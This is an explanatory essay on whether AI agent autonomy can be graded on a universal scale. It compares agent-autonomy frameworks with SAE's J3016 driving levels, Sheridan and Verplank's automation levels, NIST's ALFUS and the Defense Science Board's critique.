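# Can There Be a Universal Scale of AI Agent Autonomy?

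## What is meant by an AI agent's autonomy, and what is a scale of it for?

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment to reach a goal. Companies use agents to write code, deal with customers, close IT tickets and repair databases. Some agents wait for a person to approve every step, and others work alone for long stretches. In the past few years, researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed numbered levels to describe that difference. Some borrowed the idea from the engineering body SAE International, which defines six levels of driving automation for cars. Whether a scale for AI agents can mean the same thing in every company and country depends first on what people mean by an agent's autonomy and what they want the scale to do.

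### Agents and chatbots

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot that only answers messages will explain the refund policy. An agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date and issues the refund. If the payment system rejects the refund because the card has expired, the agent reads the error and arranges store credit instead.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, restricts the term "agent" to systems that work in a loop. The system plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome, and then repeats these steps. The AI model does the planning, while ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Engineers can also build approval checkpoints into the harness, so two products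 with the same model can give the model very different amounts of freedom.

Not everyone draws the line there, and Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, states in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions require some independence. But Anthropic's own study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used a looser test, under which any AI system with tools that let it take actions is an agent. The choice of definition affects the bottom of a scale. A system that needs a person's approval for everything belongs on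 the lowest level if having such tools is enough to make it an agent, but it hardly belongs on the scale at all if an agent must have some independence.

### Autonomy, capability and action space

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person's involvement. It is easy to confuse with capability, which is what the agent is able to do regardless of what its owner allows, and with action space, which is the set of tools, permissions and systems it can reach.

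A contrast from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, pulls autonomy and action space apart. One agent has a single harmless tool, a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums with nobody supervising. Another agent has many tools and keeps going back to its user for feedback before it continues. The calculator agent has more autonomy, although the other one could do far more damage. (Feng and colleagues call the reach of an agent's tools its "agency"; IMDA's term, action space, is harder to mistake for autonomy.)

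The same split appears in government offices. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It works almost unattended, but it can only read outside sources and cannot change official records. They compare it with a tool that can update a database record or send a formal notice, but only when an official triggers each step. In their view, both can work under strict compliance rules, the monitor because it cannot alter anything important and the more powerful tool because a person starts every action. They also separate approval from reversibility, which is whether and how easily someone can undo an action. Requiring an official's signature on a payment lowers the agent's autonomy but doesn't make the payment easier to recover.

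Capability is also distinct from autonomy, since a very able agent can still have orders to consult its user before each action. Anthropic's study has some evidence on this from Claude Code, its coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The long stretches grew smoothly, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The figures cover one product from one company, and Anthropic points out that a growing user base and a changing product also affect them. Even so, capability alone is unlikely to explain the smooth growth, because it should have produced a jump with each new model.

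Researchers disagree somewhat about how independent autonomy is from capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make with capability held fixed. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), a group at ExxonMobil, grade capability and allowed autonomy on separate five-level scales, but they limit autonomy according to capability. An agent at the lowest capability level can have only the lowest level of autonomy, where it runs only when a person calls it. The calculator agent is a difficult case for this rule, because it would probably rate near the bottom for capability, yet it seems perfectly sensible to leave it running all night. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope. Low capability is a reason to withhold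 autonomy when the task is hard or errors have serious consequences, but a much weaker reason when the task is simple arithmetic.

Even where people agree to keep these ideas separate, their terms overlap. IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for action space. It also makes autonomy depend on both the level of human involvement and how detailed the agent's instructions are. Suppose, for example, that an agent follows a fixed procedure overnight with no one watching. Its instructions suggest low autonomy, because it decides very little, but the lack of human involvement suggests high autonomy. A scale that combines the two measures needs a rule for this case, whereas one based only on human involvement would rate the agent highly autonomous.

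A smaller problem is that Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by the involvement of the *user*, and they allow the user to be another AI agent. An agent that gets a supervising agent's approval for every step would then count as low in autonomy, even if no person had looked at its work for a week. Counting only people's involvement avoids this.

### What an organisation permits and what happens in practice

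Employees are often able to do things they aren't allowed to do without asking. Zheng and colleagues use this comparison to introduce what can be called permitted autonomy, the most autonomy an organisation authorises for an agent in a given deployment. One of their examples is an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They judge it capable of running the whole job from a stated goal, but ExxonMobil has a person approve the consequential actions because filling in missing data without oversight can corrupt the systems that depend on that data.

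Actual autonomy is the autonomy an agent has in practice, and it can come to differ from the autonomy it is permitted. This usually happens when a person is required to approve each action but clicks "approve" without reading. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond, since a very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without checking them. A low rate may also mean that the agent's proposals are good, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether reviewers are checking them.

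Users also choose to give agents more autonomy. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't show that they stop paying attention. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. A scale that counted only approvals would leave out this later supervision.

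Anyone who assigns a level should therefore say whose decision it describes. The developer builds an agent, and the deployer is the organisation that configures it and puts it to use. One company can be both, as ExxonMobil is with its data agent, but often they are different. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the cases in IMDA's framework, can read files without approval by default but needs approval to edit them. An organisation or an individual user can relax these settings for a low-risk project or tighten them for one that touches live systems. A level that Tencent assigned to CodeBuddy would describe the product with its default settings. Anthropic goes further and holds that autonomy emerges from the model, the product's design and the way its user oversees it, rather than being a fixed property of a model or system.

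### Three uses for a scale

A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds, as blood groups do. An ordinal scale also ranks them, as exam grades do, though the step from C to B may not be as big as the step from B to A. Numbered labels make any scale look ordinal, even when the things they label don't form a ranking. How much this matters depends on what the scale is for, and people want autonomy scales for at least three purposes.

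**Shared vocabulary between buyers and sellers.** A company that buys an agent wants to know what the agent will do without asking, but it currently cannot tell from "Level 2" alone whether the agent will act on its systems. At Level 2 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user and the agent plan and work side by side. At ExxonMobil's Level 2, the agent gives advice and takes no action. In *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) and *CAGE-1* (2026), two other schemes for businesses, a Level 2 agent prepares an action and a person approves it. Individual users have a similar problem. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

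For this use, the definitions have to be the same across companies. They do not have to rank agents, since a buyer can work with named kinds of agent as long as everyone uses the names in the same way. Feng and colleagues propose adding a certificate from an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a private firm, that states the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. Certification would make the label more trustworthy but also harder to keep up to date, because an agent may need a new certificate if its developer adds a tool.

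**Internal approval of deployments.** These scales are for a company's own reviewers. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* advises firms to use five levels, from observing to carrying out high-impact work, rather than a plain choice between "allowed" and "not allowed". The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, uses five levels of agency to decide how each agent is reviewed. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an established impact assessment, and those higher up go to the company's systems architects, with testing where appropriate. At ExxonMobil, reviewers first rate what an agent can do and then look for a level of autonomy at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the application.

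An approval scale has to rank agents, because more autonomy is supposed to bring more scrutiny. It also has to be simple enough for lawyers and risk managers to apply, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues stopped at five levels. It doesn't have to match the scales other organizations use, since MSD's reviewers can do their work without knowing how ExxonMobil numbers its agents.

A legislature could use a scale to trigger legal duties, such as requiring insurance or an incident log for any agent above a certain level. European law already limits autonomy in some cases. As Safin and Balta point out, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for applications it classes as high-risk, and together with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it reserves some decisions for people. Under the AI Act, the duty depends on how the system is used, and a limit on autonomy follows from that duty. If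 the duty depended on the agent's level of autonomy instead, companies would have a reason to argue that their agents belong at a lower level.

This use is the most demanding. An outsider has to be able to establish an agent's level from evidence, and the threshold has to separate agents that differ in risk. Feng and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with the safety thresholds that AI developers set for themselves. One agent can earn money entirely on its own, and another can do so only after its user gives a simple approval. A threshold based on what agents achieve unaided would cover the first but not the second, though the risks are about the same. Anthropic also objects that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data on experienced users does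 suggest that people also oversee agents in ways other than approving their actions.

### Two senses of "universal"

A universal scale could mean that everyone uses the same definitions, so that "Level 3" describes the same arrangement in Singapore and in Texas. It could also mean that everyone gives the same agent the same level. People confuse the two meanings without noticing, but agreeing on definitions doesn't require agreeing on levels. Countries agree on what a kilometre per hour is and still set different speed limits on similar roads. Similarly, a bank and a games studio could buy the same coding agent, agree exactly on what each level means, and permit different levels.

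Both ideas appear in Zheng and colleagues' paper. They want criteria clear enough for different reviewers, teams and organisations to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems. But they tie permitted autonomy to the accountability an organisation is willing to accept, which will vary. They also expect other organisations to move the boundaries between levels or change the number of levels, in which case organisations would no longer share even the definitions.

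The three uses require different degrees of agreement. Buyers and sellers need common definitions but can accept different assignments. A firm can use its own definitions and assignments for internal approvals. A legal trigger requires common definitions at least wherever the law applies, and regulators must consistently place the same agent, with the same tools and supervision, on the same side of the legal threshold. Two companies could still choose different tools or supervision.

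## What does the driving automation scale actually say?

SAE International defines its driving automation levels in a 41-page document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. Many people know only the summary chart, which leaves out some important rules, such as the rule that no set of tests can establish a system's level.

### From a German legal study to a joint standard

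The levels started with Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, or BASt, which sorted automation into levels in a study of the legal consequences of automating more of a vehicle's driving. An SAE task force reviewed the study, talked with the institute and, by SAE International's account, largely adopted its levels. SAE changed the names, added a top level for systems that can drive anywhere, and defined the terms the levels rely on. SAE published the first edition in January 2014 as an information report, according to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*.

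NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published its own definitions in 2013, the year before SAE's first edition. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from a research consortium, lists the NHTSA, SAE and BASt schemes as all under consideration at the time. The US Department of Transportation chose SAE's definitions in September 2016. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers determine the level of their own systems under the department's policy, and NHTSA reviews their choices and advises them if it disagrees. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a new edition published that same month, clarified the text but kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of 2014. Another edition followed in June 2018.

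SAE produced the current edition, dated April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through a working group with members from nine countries. In the interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired SAE's J3016 committee, said she believed ISO wanted the whole industry to use the same terms. She conceded that the earlier text had contained a fair amount of North American jargon. ISO publishes the same text as PAS 22736.

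ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) was still the latest edition in September 2026, though a new one is on the way. The British standards body BSI lists the 2021 edition as current but under review. DIN, the German standards body, lists a revision project under the same title that began in August 2023.

### The parts of driving

SAE divides driving into parts and grades systems by whether the person or the system performs each part, not by how advanced the technology is.

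Most of those parts belong to what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes split-second actions, such as small steering corrections, and tactical decisions, such as when to overtake. SAE leaves out strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel, and by what route.

The dynamic driving task has six subtasks:

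- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, recognising objects and events, and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals

SAE calls watching the road and responding to what happens there "object and event detection and response". Much of the scale depends on these two tasks, because a car can keep its lane and speed well and still fail to recognise something lying in the road.

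Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for. A person may take over and keep driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

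Those design conditions are the operational design domain, or ODD. An ODD can include types of road, weather, time of day, speed and geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day along one specified route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. SAE counts all of a system's conditions as a single ODD, and the system works as designed only when all of them hold. A brief lapse doesn't necessarily count as leaving the ODD. For example, if the lane markings fade for a short stretch, a system that relies on them may be able to follow the car ahead until they return.

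### Six levels from five questions

With these parts in hand, anyone can derive the levels from a short series of questions.

A system that neither steers nor controls the speed on a sustained basis is Level 0. Even ordinary cruise control is Level 0, because it holds a set speed without reacting to traffic. So is automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it keeps its distance from the car ahead. A system that steers and controls the speed at the same time is at least Level 2.

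If the system also does all of the watching and responding, it performs the whole dynamic driving task and is at least Level 3. If it can also perform the fallback whenever necessary, it is at least Level 4, and if it also has no ODD limits, it is Level 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
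| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system can handle some objects and events but not all, so the person has to watch the road throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". General Motors' Super Cruise is still Level 2, even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

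At Level 3 the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who can stop watching the road but has to respond to an alert. SAE compares the alert to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. After the alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder. They remain Level 3 because there are places where they can't, such as a bridge with no shoulder.

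At Level 4 nobody has to respond. If the passenger is asleep when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 system does this too, and can drive wherever a typically skilled person could. Under SAE's definition, a Level 5 car may still wait out a snowstorm that a human driver couldn't drive through, and it may be limited to the United States if the reason is legal or commercial rather than technical.

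The 2021 edition also had to account for people who help remotely. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, an SAE publication on the document's history, notes that later editions covered fleet operations and remote assistance centres as well as the vehicle. Wendling's example is a driverless car that gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, can pass it only by crossing into the oncoming lane, and signals an operations centre. Although a bystander would see the same thing in both cases, the car is Level 3 if a person at the centre steers it past with a joystick and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre itself.

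### What the level number does and doesn't mean

SAE follows the definitions with a set of clarifications, and these are the rules that people most often forget.

**The manufacturer assigns the level.** Clause 8.2 of J3016 states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE International says no complete set of tests can be specified that would conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what the manufacturer expects the user to do.

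An SAE level records the roles that the manufacturer intended, and SAE applies this quite strictly. A feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, that person is still the fallback-ready user, though a negligent one. If a company is testing a Level 4 design with a safety driver on board, SAE considers it incorrect to call the vehicle Level 2, even though a person is supervising it. A level assigned this way would therefore not show a gap like the one between an AI agent's permitted and actual autonomy.

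**The levels are nominal.** SAE describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and denies that a higher number implies greater merit or more sophisticated technology. But J3016 also describes its categories, numbered 0 to 5, as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". The two statements are compatible if they refer to different things. The levels rank how much of the driving the system takes over, at least up to Level 4, but not how good or safe the system is, or how hard it was to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology, despite its lower number.

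**Each feature has exactly one level.** A system either can always perform its own fallback or sometimes needs a person, so it cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4. SAE also rules out fractions such as 2.5, which it says would blur who is responsible for what. Wendling told her interviewers "There are no in-betweens!" when they raised the industry's habit of advertising "Level 2-Plus".

**The level applies to the feature in use.** One car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. When the driver turns them all off, the car is at Level 0. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be misleading because its Level 4 feature only handles parking.

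**The levels impose no requirements.** SAE calls J3016 a convention "based upon reasoned agreement". An engineer can use it to classify a feature as Level 3 rather than Level 4, but not to conclude that the feature is unsafe or noncompliant. SAE also describes the roles J3016 assigns as technical rather than legal.

### Why a level needs an ODD beside it

What a system does is separate from the conditions in which it does it. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds. SAE acknowledges that these are two dimensions and says it collapses them into one set of levels for simplicity.

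The top of the scale shows that it combines two measures. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 moves some part of the driving from the person to the system. At Level 4 the system already does all the driving, so the step to Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when it can drive.

A level number alone therefore leaves a lot out. SAE International holds that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 requires both its level and its ODD, a combination it calls a "usage specification", such as "Level 4, at low speeds, in designated urban centres". Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much the ODD matters in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog. He describes two systems that would both legitimately be Level 4. One could pull over every kilometre and wait for a driver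 to get the car moving again, while the other could be a robotaxi that never fails inside its service area.

J3016 sorts roles into six levels but gives much less detail about ODDs, because the range of possible conditions is so wide. Manufacturers choose their own ODDs and describe them largely in their own way. SAE notes that they may base the choice on business reasons such as revenue potential and risk management, so two companies with equally good technology could reasonably publish different limits.

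### Strategic choices and the word "autonomous"

The level also doesn't reflect strategic decisions that the system makes, such as when to travel, where to go and which route to take. SAE treats these as the user's responsibility, even when navigation software helps. It accepts that a ride-hailing or delivery fleet may automate them within purposes that the operator has set, but this doesn't change the level, because the levels cover only the dynamic driving task and its fallback. The omission is fairly small for a private car, whose owner usually knows where to go, but it would be larger for an AI agent that chooses its own intermediate goals.

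SAE doesn't claim that its scale measures autonomy, and J3016 advises against using the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. SAE objects that people then broadened it to mean much the same as "automated", which hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, for example for data. Some people also reserve "autonomous" for Level 5, while others apply it to every level, and some US states have defined it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. SAE also objects that autonomy means self-government in law, whereas even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. J3016 advises against "self-driving" for similar reasons.

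### Koopman's criticisms

Koopman (2021), one of the most persistent critics of how the levels are used, considers them arguably the wrong way to describe automation to anyone except the engineers who design it. He agrees that J3016 is not a safety standard and that SAE does not claim it is, but he objects to other people using it as one.

Koopman argues that a car that did only what the definitions of Levels 2 and 3 require would probably be unsafe. At Level 2, the driver has to make up for whatever the system misses, but people are poor at supervising automation and get worse at it as the automation improves. J3016 describes driver monitoring as useful but leaves it optional. Wendling's partial answer is that every Level 2 system on the road in 2021 had some form of monitoring. She also acknowledged that the steering-wheel sensor Tesla had been using was easy to defeat with a counterweight,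 and that some users had left the driver's seat. This seems to support Koopman's view that the monitoring has to be *effective*, which J3016 does not require.

Koopman objects that Level 3 can leave the user too little time to take over. The system has to give only a few seconds' warning of its own failures, and it may give none if the vehicle has an "evident" fault, because SAE expects the user to notice. He doubts that someone absorbed in a film will notice, and he points out that people already drive with completely flat tyres. If a wheel came off in fast, heavy traffic, the car would almost certainly hit something before the user could take control. He recognises that manufacturers can do better than the minimum. They can monitor the user, or they can both detect every relevant fault automatically and limit the feature to slow traffic, where stopping in the lane is acceptable. They could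 also build a Level 4 system instead.

Safe Autonomy's *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) accuses the industry of gaming its regulators. It says companies promote J3016 as a basis for safety rules, although the standard contains none, and use what Koopman calls the "Level 2 loophole" to test vehicles on public roads without the usual oversight. The loophole follows from the clauses above. If a state's rules on autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, a company can avoid them by declaring that its feature is Level 2 and that the driver is responsible. If the company is really developing a Level 4 system, the declaration contradicts clause 8.2, but an outsider would have trouble proving it, because the level depends on the company's intentions and no test can determine it.

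Wendling believes that the market keeps companies honest, because a company that advertised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face serious liability and its competitors would probably expose it. That is plausible for companies that claim too high a level, but Koopman's loophole involves claiming too *low* a level. The incentives against that are weaker, since a company that tells drivers to stay alert has promised them less.

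Koopman has proposed replacements for SAE's levels that are based on the driver's responsibilities. *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) names four modes: Assistive, Supervised, Automated and Autonomous. The modes also cover safety tasks other than driving, which SAE's levels omit. A later version, described in autoevolution's *AV safety expert proposes a new classification for autonomy levels*, has Driver Assistance, Supervised Automation, Autonomous Operation and Vehicle Testing. The Vehicle Testing category would address the loophole, because a prototype with a person minding it could no longer pass as an ordinary driver aid. Koopman also accepts in-between labels more readily than SAE does, and in another Safe Autonomy post suggests giving "Level 2+" a proper definition, since companies use it whether or not SAE approves.

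### Do drivers misread the levels?

Koopman and others also object that the public misunderstands the scale. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* (Mehler, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers at MIT and Consumer Reports, notes that consumers are often confused about what vehicle automation can do. It cites a 2017 study by Abraham and colleagues in which people credited the automation with more responsibility than it had, based on the technology's name alone. But a driver could be misled by a name without having heard of SAE's levels.

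Wendling's interview contains a small piece of more direct evidence. Her interviewers, two senior editors at SAE's magazine group, asked whether the driver of a car with Super Cruise was the "fallback-ready user". She had to explain that the term applies only at Level 3, and that a person using Super Cruise is still driving. If specialist editors can confuse Levels 2 and 3, ordinary drivers probably can too, though one exchange doesn't establish how common the mistake is.

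Wendling defends J3016 as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public". She expects suppliers to read it carefully, and jokes that only a geek could follow how the definitions fit together. SAE also publishes a simplified version for laypeople, which she said had drawn few complaints. Her defence is fair for the technical definitions, but it fits badly with SAE's stated aims. J3016's guiding principles include being useful in "law, media, and public discourse", and SAE also wanted the first edition to educate a wider community, according to OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving levels of driving automation are defined*. Since SAE set out to give the public a vocabulary, it has some responsibility for how the public understands those terms.

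### What standardisation achieved

The scale's main achievement is giving the industry a common vocabulary, where in 2014 there were several competing ones. Wendling likes to tell critics that without J3016 they would not have the language to argue about it. Other standards can now refer to the levels instead of inventing their own. For example, a draft ISO standard for systems that partly automate driving within a lane excludes Level 3 and above from its scope. The draft cites the 2016 edition of J3016, two editions behind the current one, so shared definitions also need version numbers. The press uses the levels too. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) used them for readers of the technology site Engadget.

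Governments have had to decide separately how safe a system must be and who is liable when it fails, because the vocabulary did not settle either question. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for instance, has its own legal test for self-driving. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was approved in June 2026 (China Daily, *Automated driving global code greenlit*, 2026), more than twelve years after the first edition of J3016.

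Agreement on definitions also did not produce agreement on levels. Two manufacturers could sell nearly identical cars, one as Level 2 and the other as Level 3, and both could be using the definitions correctly, because the level depends on whether the manufacturer designed the system to need a driver who watches the road.

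## How have autonomy scales fared in other fields?

Engineers numbered levels of automation decades before SAE International did so for cars. Railway standards include such a scale, but scientific advisers to the US military told it to drop the idea.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

Many later scales descend from one by two MIT engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. Their 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater machines from a distance. Divers were then close to the limits of depth and skill, and going further put their lives at risk. No robot could yet do unfamiliar jobs on the sea floor by itself, so the MIT laboratory tried giving parts of the work to a computer. With one experimental system, SUPERMAN, an operator could record the steps for unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box, then replay them by pressing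 a button. The operator could take back control at once by pulling on the control stick.

An arm like that is neither manual nor fully automatic. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the popular belief that a system was either automated or it wasn't. The original table ran to three pages, but most people know a condensed version, which Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, reprints. In slightly simpler words, its levels are:

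1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

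As the levels rise, the list moves from advice (Levels 2 to 4) to consent (5 and 6) to what the person is told afterwards (7 to 9). A system that allows a minute for a veto and then reports only when asked fits both Level 6 and Level 8. This overlap matters little if the list is a set of possible designs, roughly as Sheridan and Verplank intended, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had to assign each system a single level.

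People did start to treat the levels as more than a menu, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that they had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics also complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on choosing a level. According to the later book, the original report was never meant to give any. The scale has remained influential. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for grading the risk of companies' AI agents, still traces the idea of autonomy levels back to the undersea report.

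### A separate level for each stage of work

In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided work into four stages and gave each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applies the model to THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles.

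| Stage | What it covers | Automation in THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering data | Relatively high |
| Information analysis | Combining and interpreting the data | Relatively high |
| Decision selection | Choosing what to do | Relatively high |
| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | Low |

THAAD would probably rate around Level 5 on the ten-level scale, since a person controls whether the action goes ahead. The same rating would probably fit a system whose operators did all the tracking and analysis and used the computer only to propose a target. The four ratings show that THAAD's operators depend on automation for nearly everything before their decision.

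Experiments suggest that the division into stages reflects real differences between kinds of automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 study by Rovira and colleagues that used a simulated battle. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One form of automation only listed the possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between units. Three others gave advice: a ranked list of every pairing, the top three, or just the best one. The advice was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the condition.

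When the automation was right, people made more accurate decisions, and the benefit grew as the advice narrowed towards a single answer. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of advice but not with the plain list of facts. The drop was larger at 80 per cent reliability than at 60, presumably because people had learned to trust advice that was usually good. An earlier air-defence study by Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference between wrong advice and wrong information. For high-risk decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues therefore recommend automating the first two stages extensively but the decision only moderately.

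The level of automation within the decision stage predicted how much good advice helped, but the harm from bad advice depended mainly on whether the automation gave advice at all. A single scale can easily obscure this distinction.

The drawback of separate ratings is that someone has to define the levels for each one. European air traffic researchers built a version of the four-stage model from 26 examples of automation on the ground and in aircraft. Their version has five levels for each of the first two stages, six for decisions and eight for actions, so an assessor has to learn 24 definitions.

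### ALFUS, and the case for abandoning levels

Unmanned military vehicles raised a different problem, because a robot that manages alone in an empty car park may be helpless in a ruined street. In 2003 the US standards agency NIST began work with military and other government bodies on a framework called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. It rates a vehicle on three axes:

- **human independence**, or how little the vehicle relies on people
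- **mission complexity**, or how demanding the job is
- **environmental complexity**, or how difficult the surroundings are

Suppose one robot patrols an empty warehouse all night without help, and another searches a collapsed building and asks its operator for directions every few minutes. On ALFUS, the first scores higher for human independence, and the second scores higher for mission complexity and environmental complexity. ALFUS can record all of these differences, whereas a scale based only on human involvement would rank the warehouse robot as more autonomous.

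The framework also allows evaluators to break a mission into tasks, score each task and combine the scores into an overall level. Combining the scores is the hard part because someone has to decide how to weigh, for example, the amount of rubble a robot faces against the time it operates without supervision. Evaluators who choose different weights will get different totals for the same robot.

NIST published the terminology and the framework, and the work later moved to an SAE committee on unmanned systems. The overall score never became a label that buyers could expect on a robot, but NIST's definitions are still cited. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses NIST's 2005 description of a fully autonomous system as one "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention". That description limits even full autonomy to a defined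 scope, while SAE's Level 5 for cars has no such limit, at least in principle.

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, went further and recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. In the board's view, levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. A system can also be at more than one level at once, because it performs several functions and may need a person for some of them. For example, a drone might hold its course unaided while an analyst studies every image it sends back, and the division of work may change when it lands.

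The board proposed that designers ask which decisions to delegate, to whom, and at which point in the mission. Designers would consider everyone from the vehicle's operator to the commander, and weigh trade-offs such as peak performance against the ability to cope with surprises.

The argument about simultaneous levels is very strong against a single number for a whole vehicle, but weaker against levels for individual functions. SAE avoided the problem two years later, when it began grading each driving feature separately. The board was also advising people who design and buy complicated systems, and they need much more information than a label can hold. A label may still help customers who only want to know whether they must stay awake while the car drives.

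### Do levels help designers?

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had a similar argument in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop an earlier set of levels, opened the issue with a review of the criticisms of such levels. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of them, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question.

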